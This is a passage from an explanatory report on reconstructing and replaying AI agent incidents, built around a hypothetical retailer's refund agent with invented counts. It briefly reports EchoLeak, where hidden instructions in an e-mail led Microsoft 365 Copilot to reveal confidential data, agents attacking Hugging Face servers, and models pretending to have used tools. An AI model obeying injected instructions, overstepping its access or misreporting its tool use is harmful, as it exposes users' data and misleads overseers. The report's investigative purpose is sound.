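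If the retailer has to simulate the missing guidance, it can try several versions, such as one that allows goodwill refunds, one that forbids them, and a search that finds nothing. If the agent refunds about equally often under all three, the missing guidance probably matters little. If the agent refunds only when the invented guidance allows it, the result depends on a document the retailer doesn't have, and the retailer should report only the first changed action.

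## Can past web pages and databases be rebuilt?

The retailer may be able to recover the missing guidance instead of inventing it. It may also be able to recover the text of the old returns page if its log doesn't include it.

The retailer should start with its own systems. It published the returns page, so its website software may have kept earlier versions and the dates they went live. If the agent had read another company's page, the retailer would have to ask that company or look in a public archive.

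### What does a web archive save?

The nonprofit Internet Archive runs the best-known public archive, the Wayback Machine. Its crawler requests a page from a website's server and stores the files that come back, along with the date. When someone opens this capture later, their browser rebuilds the page from the stored files.

The crawler doesn't log in, so it can't save a customer's order page or a price that only members see. It may also save the returns policy for a different country, or miss parts of a page that appear only after a visitor clicks a button. The search box on an archived shop usually doesn't work, because the archive has the shop's pages but not the software that ran searches.

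Scripts can also change an archived page after its capture. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025), a paper on recording websites for research, explains that scripts can depend on the current time, random values and the computer's resources. If a script on the returns page calculated the refund deadline from the current date, a September capture opened in December would show the wrong deadline.

An archive may save the parts of a page on different days. Suppose it saved the main file of the returns page on September 18 and a second file, which holds the refund rules, on November 2. The rebuilt page would combine September's layout with November's rules, a version no customer ever saw.

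*PixelConfig* (2026) compared live websites with their latest Wayback Machine captures to measure how often the captures lacked the Meta Pixel, a script that tracks visitors for advertising. Of 1,000 popular sites, 101 had the script, but only 50 of their captures did. Of 1,000 health sites, 72 had it, compared with 43 captures. In eight of the 80 missing cases, the archive had captured an error message, and in four it had saved only its own toolbar and frame. Some sites may also have added the script after their last capture. Ordinary text is easier to archive than a tracking script, but refund rules that a script loads could go missing in the same way.

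Even a complete capture may not be from the day the agent read the page. Suppose the archive has the returns page from September 12 and September 28, and the agent read it on September 20. If both captures contain the same passage about refunds, the agent probably saw it too. If only the first contains it, the retailer knows that the page changed but not whether it changed before the agent read it. The retailer can run the replay with each version to see whether the difference affects the result.

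### How much of the web is lost or archived?

*Pew Research on Link Rot* (2024) found that, in October 2023, a quarter of web pages from the previous decade no longer loaded. Of all the pages checked, 16% had disappeared from sites that still worked, and 9% belonged to sites that were gone entirely. About 8% of pages from 2023 had disappeared by that October, so an investigation can lose evidence within months.

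The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) looked up Pew's 5.4 million addresses in the Wayback Machine:

| | In the Wayback Machine | Not in it |
|---|---|---|
| Page still loads | 56% | 18% |
| Page no longer loads | 16% | About 10% |

An investigator's chances are lower than the 72% total for archived pages. The Internet Archive counted an address if it had any capture, but the retailer needs one from around September 20. The check also relied on the servers' status codes, so it counted an error page with a normal code as a working page. Pew had also taken many of its addresses from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that the Wayback Machine has absorbed in recent years, so the archive may cover recent pages less well outside Pew's sample.

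These figures count pages that disappeared, not pages whose text changed at the same address. Changed pages are more dangerous for a replay because they load normally and nothing warns the investigator. To test how such changes affect the scoring of web agents, *EverydayBench* (2026) kept the agents' answers to 77 tasks fixed and checked them against live pages again after 20 and 30 days, so any change in the scores came from the web. The comparison between agents stayed largely stable, but this is little help to an investigator who needs the exact wording of one page.

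News pages are becoming harder to find in archives. The New York Times began a "hard block" of the Wayback Machine in late 2025, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*. Publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive to train models. The Internet Archive says in its *FAQ Publishers Blocking the Wayback Machine* that it limits and monitors access to prevent abuse. By April 2026, 23 major news sites and Reddit were blocking the archive's crawler, and the Guardian was filtering its articles out of the archive's public interface, according to a summary of WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* then reported that more than 340 local American news sites were restricting it. The blocks probably won't affect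 a shop's returns page, but they matter to anyone investigating an agent that researches the news.

### Captures made during the run

An operator can avoid most of these problems by saving each page when the agent reads it. The operator can save the page in several forms, but the model may have received only one of them.

| Capture | What it contains | Did the model receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public archive | Files that the server sent to a crawler, often on another day | No |
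| Network recording | Files that the server sent to the agent's browser | Usually only after a tool had converted them |
| Text or page outline from the tool | The tool's output | Yes, unless the harness shortened it |
| Screenshot | The part of the page visible on the screen | Only if the agent works from images |

The web agents in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, for example, receive a text snapshot from Playwright, a browser-control tool. These snapshots usually list a page's text, links and buttons but leave out most of its code. The retailer would have to run an archived returns page through the same version of its page-fetching tool to recreate what the refund agent received. If that tool cut every page off after 2,000 words and the refund passage came later, the model never received the passage, even though the archive, the network recording and the retailer's website files all contain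 it.

If the retailer also wants to reuse encrypted reasoning, even one changed character can make the prefix check fail, so the tool's exact output is the most useful thing to save. A network recording is a good backup because it lets the retailer check whether the tool dropped something important.

Search results are nearly impossible to rebuild. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) used Tavily, a hosted search service that doesn't disclose its index, ranking method or how often it updates. The same query can return different excerpts in a different order on another day, which can change how many searches an agent needs. The paper recommends saving the raw responses so other researchers can replay them. *VistaHop* (2026) records the search provider, time, query and ranked results for the same reason.

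Saving only excerpts from web pages is risky. *LongSearchEval* (2026) keeps excerpts from the pages its agents cited. Excerpts that support an agent's answer may be enough to score it, but they could leave out the passage that misled the agent.

### Rewinding a database

Past data is often easier to recover from a database than from the web, because many databases log every change so that they can recover from a crash. In point-in-time recovery, an administrator restores a full backup and reapplies the logged changes in order, stopping at a chosen moment. This requires a backup from before that moment and an unbroken log between the two. It normally produces a separate copy of the database, which a test agent can safely use.

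Some databases also offer system-versioned tables. Whenever a row changes, the database keeps the old version and records when it started and stopped being current. A query "as of" time *t* then returns the version for which

start ≤ *t* < end

The retailer must turn this feature on before the changes it wants to trace, since the database can't create a history afterwards.

#### A row that changed twice

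Suppose the retailer keeps its guidance in a system-versioned table. The agent issued the refund at 14:03 on September 20. The row on goodwill refunds, which sets the largest amount the agent may give without asking staff, has changed twice since then:

| Goodwill limit | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | March 2, 09:00 | October 3, 11:20 |
| $100 | October 3, 11:20 | November 10, 16:45 |
| $0 | November 10, 16:45 | Still current |

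An "as of" query for 14:03 on September 20 returns $500. The retailer would get the same answer by restoring that morning's backup and reapplying changes up to 14:03, because both edits to the row came later. If it undid only the latest change, it would get $100, which is wrong. An audit log that recorded only new values would contain $100 and $0 but not the original $500.

The choice of guidance could reverse the result of the retailer's test. Suppose all of the unrecorded calls in the previous section's invented counts (10 with the original page and 60 with the passage removed) were searches for goodwill refunds, and the agent refunds the $480 whenever the limit allows it:

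| Guidance served | Refunds with original page | Refunds with passage removed | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December's $0 limit | 70% | 30% | Down 40 points |
| September's $500 limit | 80% | 90% | Up 10 points |

The retailer would conclude that the passage caused many of the refunds if it used December's guidance, but with September's guidance it would find that the agent usually had another way to justify them.

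The retailer also has to convert the time of the agent's action to Coordinated Universal Time, which Microsoft's SQL Server uses for these start and end times. If the agent acted at 14:03 in New York in September, the query has to be for 18:03. Even then, the result can differ from what the agent read, because SQL Server dates a change from the start of the transaction (the group of edits that takes effect together). If someone began an edit at 14:02 New York time and it took effect at 14:04, that query returns the new value, although the agent would normally have read the old one or had to wait.

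#### How long does the history last?

The periods that vendors have long published are mostly too short for a complaint that takes months to reach a manager:

| Product | How far back it can usually go |
|---|---|
| Amazon RDS, automated backups | Up to 35 days |
| Azure SQL Database, point-in-time restore | 7 days by default, up to 35 |
| Google BigQuery, time travel | 7 days by default |
| Google Spanner, past versions | 1 hour by default, up to 7 days |
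| Snowflake, Time Travel | 1 day by default, up to 90 on its Enterprise edition |
| SQL Server, system-versioned tables | No limit unless the operator sets one |

Vendors revise these limits, and operators often choose shorter periods to save money, so the retailer has to check its own settings. By December 5, the refund was 76 days old, so only two options in the table could still return the September 20 guidance: Snowflake at its longest setting or a system-versioned table.

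Many companies also keep monthly backups for much longer. These can't be rolled forward to September 20 once the change log is gone, but if the backups from September 1 and October 1 both show a $500 limit, the limit was probably $500 on September 20 as well.

### What does a restored database leave out?

The agent probably read the guidance table indirectly, perhaps by searching a separate index that ranks articles by how closely they match the query. Restoring the table doesn't restore that index, and an index rebuilt with newer software may rank a different article first. The original index could also have been out of date. If an employee edited an article in the morning and the index updated only at night, an agent searching that afternoon would have received the old text.

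Outside services have their own databases. The retailer can restore its record of the coffee machine's delivery, but it can't make the courier's tracking system return the same results as in September. The retailer may be able to reconstruct some of those results from notifications the courier sent at the time.

Permissions can change what an agent finds even when the data is restored correctly. If the retailer opens the restored copy with an administrator's account, the agent may receive an article that its own account couldn't read in September. The retailer therefore has to restore the access rules too, which may be in a separate system with its own history.

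A restored copy can also bring back personal data that the retailer has since deleted. If the customer asked the retailer to erase their account in October, the September backup may still contain it, and privacy law may require the retailer to delete it again. The retailer could instead invent a customer with the same order date, price and loyalty status. This should work for testing the refund passage, unless the agent relied on something in the real customer's history that the retailer didn't copy.

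### Frozen sites and rebuilt files

Researchers who test web agents face a similar problem, because a test gives different results when its websites change. Some therefore use frozen copies. Each task in *WARC-Bench* (2025) runs on a website rebuilt from one archive file, and a program checks whether the agent reached the right result. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaces live web search with a fixed collection of documents that people have checked. *TimeWarp* (2026) tests how agents cope with change, using rebuilt versions of sites from different periods.

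Frozen copies give every agent the same conditions, but they don't recreate what a particular agent saw. The retailer could still freeze the sites its agent can reach before starting a series of replays, so that a site changing halfway through can't affect one set of replays more than the other. The replays would then show how the agent behaves with December's pages.

An investigator can sometimes rebuild files from the agent's own log. *Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale for agents that work with files and commands. Its software collects from each log the earliest version of every file the agent saw, before the agent changed it. Files the agent never opened are missing from the log, and long outputs may have been cut off.

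The researchers then had a model judge whether each rebuilt folder contained enough to work on the original task. Replaying the log was enough for 40.2% of 38,294 folders from general command-line work and 20.1% of 1,900 software projects. When another model filled in the missing files, the shares rose to 93.5% and 77.1%. The average command-line folder went from 2.9 files to 22.4, so most of the files in a completed folder were invented. This is fine for creating training tasks, which was the researchers' aim, but in an investigation an invented file could change the agent's decision.

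Wu and colleagues also point out that combining several logs from the same folder can recover more of it. The retailer could do the same with its guidance. If another agent searched for goodwill refunds in September and the retailer logged the result, that log may contain the answer the replay needs.

### How accurate are simulated tools?

When nothing remains of the original tool, the retailer can ask a language model to imitate its replies. OpenAI gave its simulator the old code and past results, and models without them make many more mistakes.

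*MCP-Persona* (2026) tested simulations of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark against 50 real interactions, half of which had failed. A simulation based only on the tools' documentation got an F1 score of 53.3%, where 100% would mean no errors. It often rejected valid requests because of rules it had invented, and it returned generic error messages in place of Lark's specific ones. The researchers got much closer to the real replies by exploring how the tools behaved and then writing code to imitate them.

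*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Alibaba, 2026) compared simulated replies with real ones at 2,170 steps from agents' runs. A judge model scored the simulated replies on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The best simulator averaged 58.7 out of 100. Web search was the hardest tool to imitate, with a best score of 37.8, and factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities. The scores rate the quality of the replies, not the percentage that were correct.

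#### Tools that change data

Simulators do much worse when a tool call changes the data. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a tool's code, the complete data before a call and the call itself, and asked them to predict the tool's reply and the data afterwards. The models got the data right at least 99% of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Letting them reason first raised that range to 19% to 25%.

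The test was strict, because one wrong field made the whole prediction wrong. The models couldn't have predicted some fields, such as the exact time of an update, from the information they had. But they also made avoidable errors. When one call added three wildlife sightings, DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. Three other models rejected valid latitudes, such as 38.75.

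A model that imitates a tool can give the correct reply but change the data wrongly. When a call changed at least three things and the model got the data wrong, four of the seven models still gave the right reply in 50% to 64% of cases. For example, the agent might read that it had refunded $480 while the simulated order still listed the refund as unpaid. The error would appear only if the agent looked up the order again. The retailer should use ordinary code for refunds and other changes, and let a model imitate only tools that read information.

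### Do agents behave differently in a simulation?

One way to find out is to let an agent complete a task with simulated tools and then repeat its actions in the real environment. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* did this with two text games, using one simulator that had only instructions and another that could also consult information from old logs:

| Game and simulator | Success in the real game | Success in the simulation | Success when the simulated run's actions were repeated in the real game |
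|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, instructions only | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, with old logs | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, instructions only | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, with old logs | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

The simulator that had only instructions made both games look slightly easier than they were, and almost none of the agent's apparent successes in ALFWorld were real. The old logs helped a great deal. In a separate test of single replies from a simulated online shop, logs from three runs raised the score from 77.3 to 85.4 out of 100.

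Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, argue that a simulated reply should be judged by what the agent does next. If *o* is the real result and *ô* the simulated one, the ideal is

M(*a* | *p*, *h* + *ô*, *r*) = M(*a* | *p*, *h* + *o*, *r*), for every action *a*

Similar wording is a poor guide to whether an agent could make the same choice from a rebuilt page. The researchers took pages of search results from a simulated shop and removed either the product that the agent was about to choose or some irrelevant products. On a standard measure of text similarity, the page without the chosen product scored 0.974 out of 1, even though the agent could no longer make the same choice from it. The page without the irrelevant products scored only 0.859, although it still contained the chosen product.

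Their own measure uses a second model to calculate how likely the agent's recorded next action is after each version of the result. If *ℓ* is the average log-probability of each token in that action, the score is

exp(−|*ℓ*(simulated) − *ℓ*(real)|)

If the tokens of the refund request have a typical probability of 0.8 after the real guidance and 0.2 after the simulated guidance, the score is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. On this measure, the page without the chosen product scored 0.100 and the page without the irrelevant products scored 0.763.

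Huang and colleagues trained simulators to do well on this measure. In a text game, the weakest agent they tested had appeared to succeed at 42.5% of the tasks it failed in reality, and the new training cut this to 9.5%. The training helped much less with a strong agent in an online shop. Of the tasks GPT-5 completed in the real shop, 73% still succeeded when its actions came from the original simulator, compared with 74% after the new training.

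*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found no such difference on a narrower question. It tested how often four OpenAI models pretended to have used a tool, giving them the same 320 tasks with real and simulated tools. The models called tools in 84.7% of cases under both conditions, and the rates of pretending differed by 2.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But a model sees a tool's reply only if it calls the tool, so this test could hardly have detected the effect of a bad simulation.

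The retailer can run a more relevant test on its own logs. It hides a recorded result, such as an order lookup, generates a replacement with the simulator, and then samples the agent's next action many times with the real result and many times with the simulated one. If the agent issues refunds much more often after the simulated lookup, the simulator isn't good enough. If the rates are close, the retailer can trust simulated order lookups more. It would learn little about the goodwill search, because a simulator can imitate the style of the retailer's guidance perfectly without having any information about the $500 limit that applied in September.

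## Which gaps invalidate a replay, and which only weaken it?

An investigator who can't recover a missing input has to substitute something for it or leave it out. Leaving it out also changes what the replay tests. For example, a replay without the retailer's 30-day rule shows how the agent behaves when it has no such rule. The investigator can find out how much the result depends on this choice by trying several options.

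### A test for gaps

A gap invalidates a replay for a given claim if some plausible way of filling it would reverse the claim. If every plausible way of filling it supports the claim but the size of the effect varies, the gap only weakens the replay. If no way of filling it could change the result, the gap doesn't matter for that claim.

To apply the test, the investigator lists candidates for the missing input, runs the same replays with each of them and reports the whole range of results. Let *f* be one candidate, F the set of plausible candidates, and D(*f*) the fall in the refund rate when the retailer removes the passage from the returns page in replays that use *f*. The retailer reports

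lowest D(*f*) to highest D(*f*), over every *f* in F

Suppose a team decided beforehand that the passage "mattered" if removing it lowers the refund rate by at least 20 percentage points. If the drop ranges from 25 to 45 points across the possible inputs, that supports the claim that the passage mattered. A range of 2 to 45 points doesn't, because the true input might be the one that gives 2. A range of 2 to 8 points supports the claim that the passage made little difference.

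Econometricians call this approach partial identification. Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that researchers should report every conclusion that fits their data and well-supported assumptions, instead of picking one and treating it as known. A larger sample reduces statistical imprecision but not the uncertainty from missing data. The retailer could run 10,000 replays with one guessed system prompt and get a very precise refund rate, but if the guess is wrong, the rate is for an agent it never deployed.

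The range may be too wide to be useful. According to Manski, the statistician William Cochran helped propose worst-case calculations for incomplete surveys in 1954 but later thought the results too large to be useful. An investigator who allowed any system prompt would have the same problem, because different prompts could produce almost any refund rate. The candidate prompts therefore have to fit what the investigator knows. A prompt that tells the agent to refund everyone isn't plausible if the agent refused other late returns that afternoon.

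### How wrong would a guess have to be?

When a gap could be filled in too many ways to list, the investigator can calculate how extreme the missing input would have to be to reverse the claim. Medical researchers call this a tipping-point analysis. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes its use in the evoke and evoke+ trials. The method fills in missing results with estimates, then makes those estimates steadily worse until the trial's conclusion changes. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* suggests it for cases where researchers struggle to choose specific values for the unknowns.

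The retailer can do the same for replays that end in a call with no recorded answer. The earlier invented counts were 70 refunds and 10 unrecorded calls in 100 replays with the original page, and 30 and 60 with the passage removed. Suppose that a share *s* of the unfinished replays would have gone on to a refund, and that *s* is the same for both pages. Removing the passage makes no difference when

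70 + 10*s* = 30 + 60*s*

which gives *s* = 0.8. The passage therefore made refunds more likely unless at least 80% of the unfinished replays would have ended in one. The two shares may also differ. If none of the 10 unfinished replays with the original page would have ended in a refund, the tipping point falls to 67% (40 of 60).

The result stops being statistically significant at a share of about 55%, well before it reverses. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* reports the same pattern in a simulated medical study. The confidence interval began to include zero when the researchers assumed that missing patients had done 4.7 points worse than predicted, but the estimate didn't reach zero until they assumed 7.2 points. They then asked whether 7.2 was realistic, given that known differences between patients who did and didn't respond corresponded to 4 to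 6 points.

The retailer has to make a similar judgement about its 80% figure. If staff remember that the September guidance usually allowed goodwill refunds, a share above 80% is plausible, so the gap invalidates the claim.

### What if the true filling isn't on the list?

The retailer might try three system prompts when the agent ran under a fourth that nobody thought of. A claim that holds under all three may fail under the fourth. Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem with inferring that the best available explanation is true. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) sets out Bas van Fraassen's objection that the best available explanation may be only "the best of a bad lot", since people hardly ever consider every possible explanation.

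The retailer can answer this by concluding only that the passage mattered if the agent ran under one of the three prompts. It has to keep the "if" whenever it repeats the result. Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* separates philosophers who reject van Fraassen's objection from those who accept that they need to restate the inference. The retailer's conditional conclusion is a restatement of this kind.

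A conditional conclusion depends on which candidate prompts are on the list, and the retailer has an interest in leaving some out. If its own instructions caused the refund, it may prefer candidates that make the returns page look like the cause. It should therefore settle the list before seeing any results and let the customer or an outside investigator add to it. It can also drop a candidate prompt that fails a statistical comparison with the agent's saved conversations.

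The objection is weaker when the test goes against a claim. One plausible candidate that reverses the claim invalidates the replay, however many other candidates are added, unless evidence rules that candidate out. The test is therefore better at showing that a replay fails to support a claim than at showing that the claim is true.

### Three gaps and four claims

A log is often enough to establish what an agent did. Investigators also want to know whether the agent would do it again, whether its stated reason mattered, and what would have happened if something had been different. A log alone may not settle these questions, because they are about runs that never took place. *Learning What to Skip* (2026) proves a version of this limit for workflows in which several agents work in sequence. Two worlds can produce identical logs of the full workflow but differ in what would have happened if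 one agent had been skipped, so no analysis of those logs alone can tell the worlds apart.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how easily someone can infer a false cause from a log. In a large collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived in a response from a service, but 84.6% of the test tasks delivered their attack that way. The 84.9% figure may therefore only reflect how the benchmark's designers distributed the attacks, rather than any special danger in service responses.

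The table gives a verdict for each combination of gap and claim, assuming that the investigator knows nothing about the missing input but still has the other two. In the environment row, the pages and databases have changed, but the log holds every result the agent's tools returned.

| What is missing | What the agent did | Whether it would do it again | Whether the stated reason mattered | What would have followed otherwise |
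|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Unaffected: the log has every tool call | Weakened: fresh reasoning gives the agent's usual rate, which may differ from the rate after its original reasoning | Weakened: re-running from the edit still tests the reason, but nobody can read whether the agent wrote it down at the time | Weakened: replays give the chance of each outcome but can't continue the original plan |
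| System prompt | Unaffected: the log has every tool call | Invalid: a few missing sentences can change the rate greatly | Invalid: a missing instruction could be the real cause, or a rule that the stated reason had to outweigh | Invalid: the missing instructions also affect what the agent does instead |
| Environment | Weakened: a recorded result can be false, and nobody can check it against the old system | Unaffected: the recorded results include everything the model had read | Weakened: the edit can prompt calls that have no recorded result | Invalid: new actions need responses that the log doesn't contain |

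The gap in the environment row is more serious if a result is also missing from the record, as the text of the returns page is. Until the retailer finds possible versions of that text, it can't tell whether the agent would issue the refund again or whether the page was the reason for it.

The column on what the agent did covers only its actions. The log contains a $480 refund, but whether the agent was allowed to issue it is a separate claim. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a record can't settle a question when the answer depends on something outside it. To show that an agent had valid authority, for example, the record has to include what the agent was authorised to do and whether that permission was still in force when the agent used it. For the refund, the record would need the 30-day rule from the system prompt and the goodwill limit as it stood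 at 14:03 on September 20. A missing prompt therefore doesn't affect the claim that the agent issued a refund, but it invalidates the claim that the agent broke its instructions. Janssen supports the argument with four constructed cases and has planned a test with expert panels, but reports no results from it.

Missing reasoning is most damaging to claims about what an agent knew, such as whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew its servers were off limits.

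Even with a complete text record, you usually can't tell what a particular run would have done if something had been different, because that requires exact replay. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) reruns the model on the changed prompt with the same random numbers used to choose its original words, and uses a model of the environment to supply responses to any new actions. Operators of hosted models don't receive those random numbers.

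### The refund case with six fillings

The verdicts in the table can improve once the retailer narrows down what is missing. Suppose that it has the template for its system prompt but not the finished text, and two archived copies of the returns page but not the copy its agent read. Three prompts fit what it knows:

- The **standard prompt** allows refunds within 30 days and sends later requests to staff.
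- The **loyalty prompt** adds a line telling the agent to do what it can to keep loyal customers happy. The log doesn't record whether this customer belonged to the loyalty scheme.
- The **old prompt** has no 30-day rule and tells the agent to follow the public returns page. The retailer replaced it on September 20 and doesn't know whether the change had reached the agent by 14:03.

In the September 12 copy of the page, the retailer accepts returns for 60 days. In the September 28 copy, it may accept late returns at its discretion. The pages are otherwise identical, so removing the returns passage from either one leaves the same text.

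Changing the system prompt could make the old reasoning fail the prefix check, so the retailer starts every replay from the customer's first message and lets the model reason afresh. A restored copy of its September systems answers the agent's calls. Each replay ends when the agent issues the refund or passes the request to staff. The retailer runs 100 replays for each combination of prompt and page, 900 in all. The table gives the number that ended in a refund, and all the counts are invented:

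| System prompt | September 12 page | September 28 page | Passage removed | Fall when the passage is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72 | 64 | 30 | 42 or 34 points |
| Loyalty | 91 | 90 | 88 | 3 or 2 points |
| Old | 95 | 80 | 45 | 50 or 35 points |

#### The result that survives

With a refund passage on the page, the agent issued the refund in 64% to 95% of replays. The lowest rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 73%, so the claim that the agent would issue this refund more often than not holds for all six fillings. The retailer can report that, if the agent ran under one of these prompts and read one of these pages, it would usually issue the refund in this situation.

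The retailer can conclude, without knowing which prompt was in use, that other late requests may have ended the same way, and it can search its records for them.

#### The result that doesn't

The agent said it issued the refund because the returns page allowed it. Under the standard and old prompts, removing the passage that allows the refund lowers the refund rate by 34 to 50 points, which is above the retailer's threshold of 20. Under the loyalty prompt, the measured fall is at most 3 points, and the largest fall consistent with the data is about 12, so the agent would have refunded a loyal customer almost regardless of the page. Because the agent's claim fails under one plausible version of the missing prompt, the gap invalidates the replay as a test of that claim.

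Averaging the six results would hide this. The average fall is 28 points, above the threshold, but the agent ran under only one prompt. If that was the loyalty prompt, the passage hardly mattered. Each comparison also has to stay within one prompt. A retailer that compared 72 refunds under the standard prompt with 88 under the loyalty prompt would wrongly conclude that removing the passage made refunds more common.

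The missing page matters much less. For any one prompt, switching between the two versions of the page changes the size of the fall but never moves it across the 20-point threshold. The retailer should therefore look for the customer's loyalty status before trying to recover the page's exact wording. If an old newsletter list shows that the customer never joined the scheme, the loyalty prompt can be ruled out. The range then narrows to between 34 and 50 points, all above the threshold, and the agent's explanation still stands.

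If the retailer can't find the loyalty status, it could use a probability instead. Suppose that 10% of its customers belong to the scheme, that it has ruled out the old prompt, and that the agent read the September 12 page. The agent refunds slightly more often under the loyalty prompt, so the refund itself is weak evidence for that prompt. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the agent was using it is

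(0.10 × 0.91) / (0.10 × 0.91 + 0.90 × 0.72) ≈ 12%

The agent's explanation then has about an 88% chance of passing the 20-point test. This is a stronger conclusion than the range, but it also assumes that this customer was typical. Stronger assumptions make an inference less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Loyal customers may be more likely to ask for late refunds, in which case 12% would be too low. The retailer should report the range first and the probability separately, along with the assumption behind it.

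Because the prompt is missing, the retailer also can't tell whether this particular refund depended on the passage. Under the loyalty prompt, only 12 of 100 replays without the passage ended with staff. So if the estimates are accurate, at most 12 of the 91 refunds with the September 12 page, or about 13%, could have depended on the passage. Under the standard prompt, at least 53% of refunds depended on it, whichever page the agent read.

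### The smallest record that would have closed each gap

The retailer could have closed the most damaging gap with two short entries in its log, the customer's loyalty status and the version number of the prompt. The other gaps would have needed more, but still not much:

| Gap | Smallest record that closes it | What the retailer still couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The template's version and the values filled into it, if version control keeps the template | Recover text that the model's provider added |
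| Returns page | The exact text that the page-fetching tool returned | Find out what other pages said that day |
| Reasoning | The encrypted blocks in their original places, with the model and account that produced them | Read the reasoning or edit part of it |
| Calls the agent never made | A dated history of the guidance and other data the agent could search | Reproduce the replies of outside services |

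The retailer could have kept most of this in one file. If it had saved the exact request that led to the refund, along with the response, it would not have needed candidate versions of the prompt or the page. An operator that relies on OpenAI's stored responses has to save the history as well.

A formal, signed log format doesn't guarantee that a log contains these items. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes such a format for the software company JFrog. It can record prompts, reasoning, tool calls and their results, and it distinguishes the model that the harness requested from the one that answered. But it requires only a session identifier, the harness's name and version, and a list of events with their times and types. The model is optional. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't prove that the record is complete or true, so a retailer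 could produce a correctly signed log that nobody could replay.

### What should investigators ask for?

Ezell and colleagues give the most useful starting list in their incident analysis framework, from August 2025. They separate what should go into every incident report from the more sensitive material that companies should keep and hand over if an investigation needs it:

| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
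|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with timestamps |
| The system | Exact model and system version, temperature and random seeds | Records of changes to the model and harness, and in serious cases access to the system itself |
| Tools | Each tool's version, abilities and instructions, with archived copies of public documentation | What the agent tried to do, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

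Records of a tool's state before, during and after a run are especially valuable for a counterfactual replay, because a copy of the earlier state can answer tool calls that the log doesn't cover. Ezell and colleagues mark seeds, versions, temperature and access to the model as useful mainly for reconstructing an incident, and these are the items an ordinary audit is most likely to overlook.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Security researchers had shown that an e-mail with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public reports described the attack but didn't explain why the assistant followed the instructions. To find out, Ezell and colleagues would ask for the e-mail, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of Microsoft's defences. Much the same items are missing in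 the refund case.

Under the framework, investigators request reasoning traces, but operators of current hosted models usually can't supply these in readable form. Investigators should therefore also request the encrypted blocks, the provider's list of any reasoning it removed, and the token counts, and they should do so quickly. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an investigation begins, with longer periods for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases.

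### Would the EU AI Act require these records?

The European Union's AI Act will require logs only from AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing as examples. The logging rules probably won't apply to the refund agent, because handling returns would normally fall outside these categories.

Even a high-risk agent could comply with Article 12 of the EU AI Act without keeping enough for a replay. The text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires automatic recording of events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system. It sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, and doesn't mention system prompts, reasoning or tool call results. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* also notes that the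 Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* reads the duty more strictly. It argues that when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks, even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions falls short, because many failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what.

The retention period would have been long enough for the refund case. Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires companies that provide high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the complaint reached the retailer's manager within three months.

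None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as employment and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. The same regulation lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to keep data that the office needs to check compliance.
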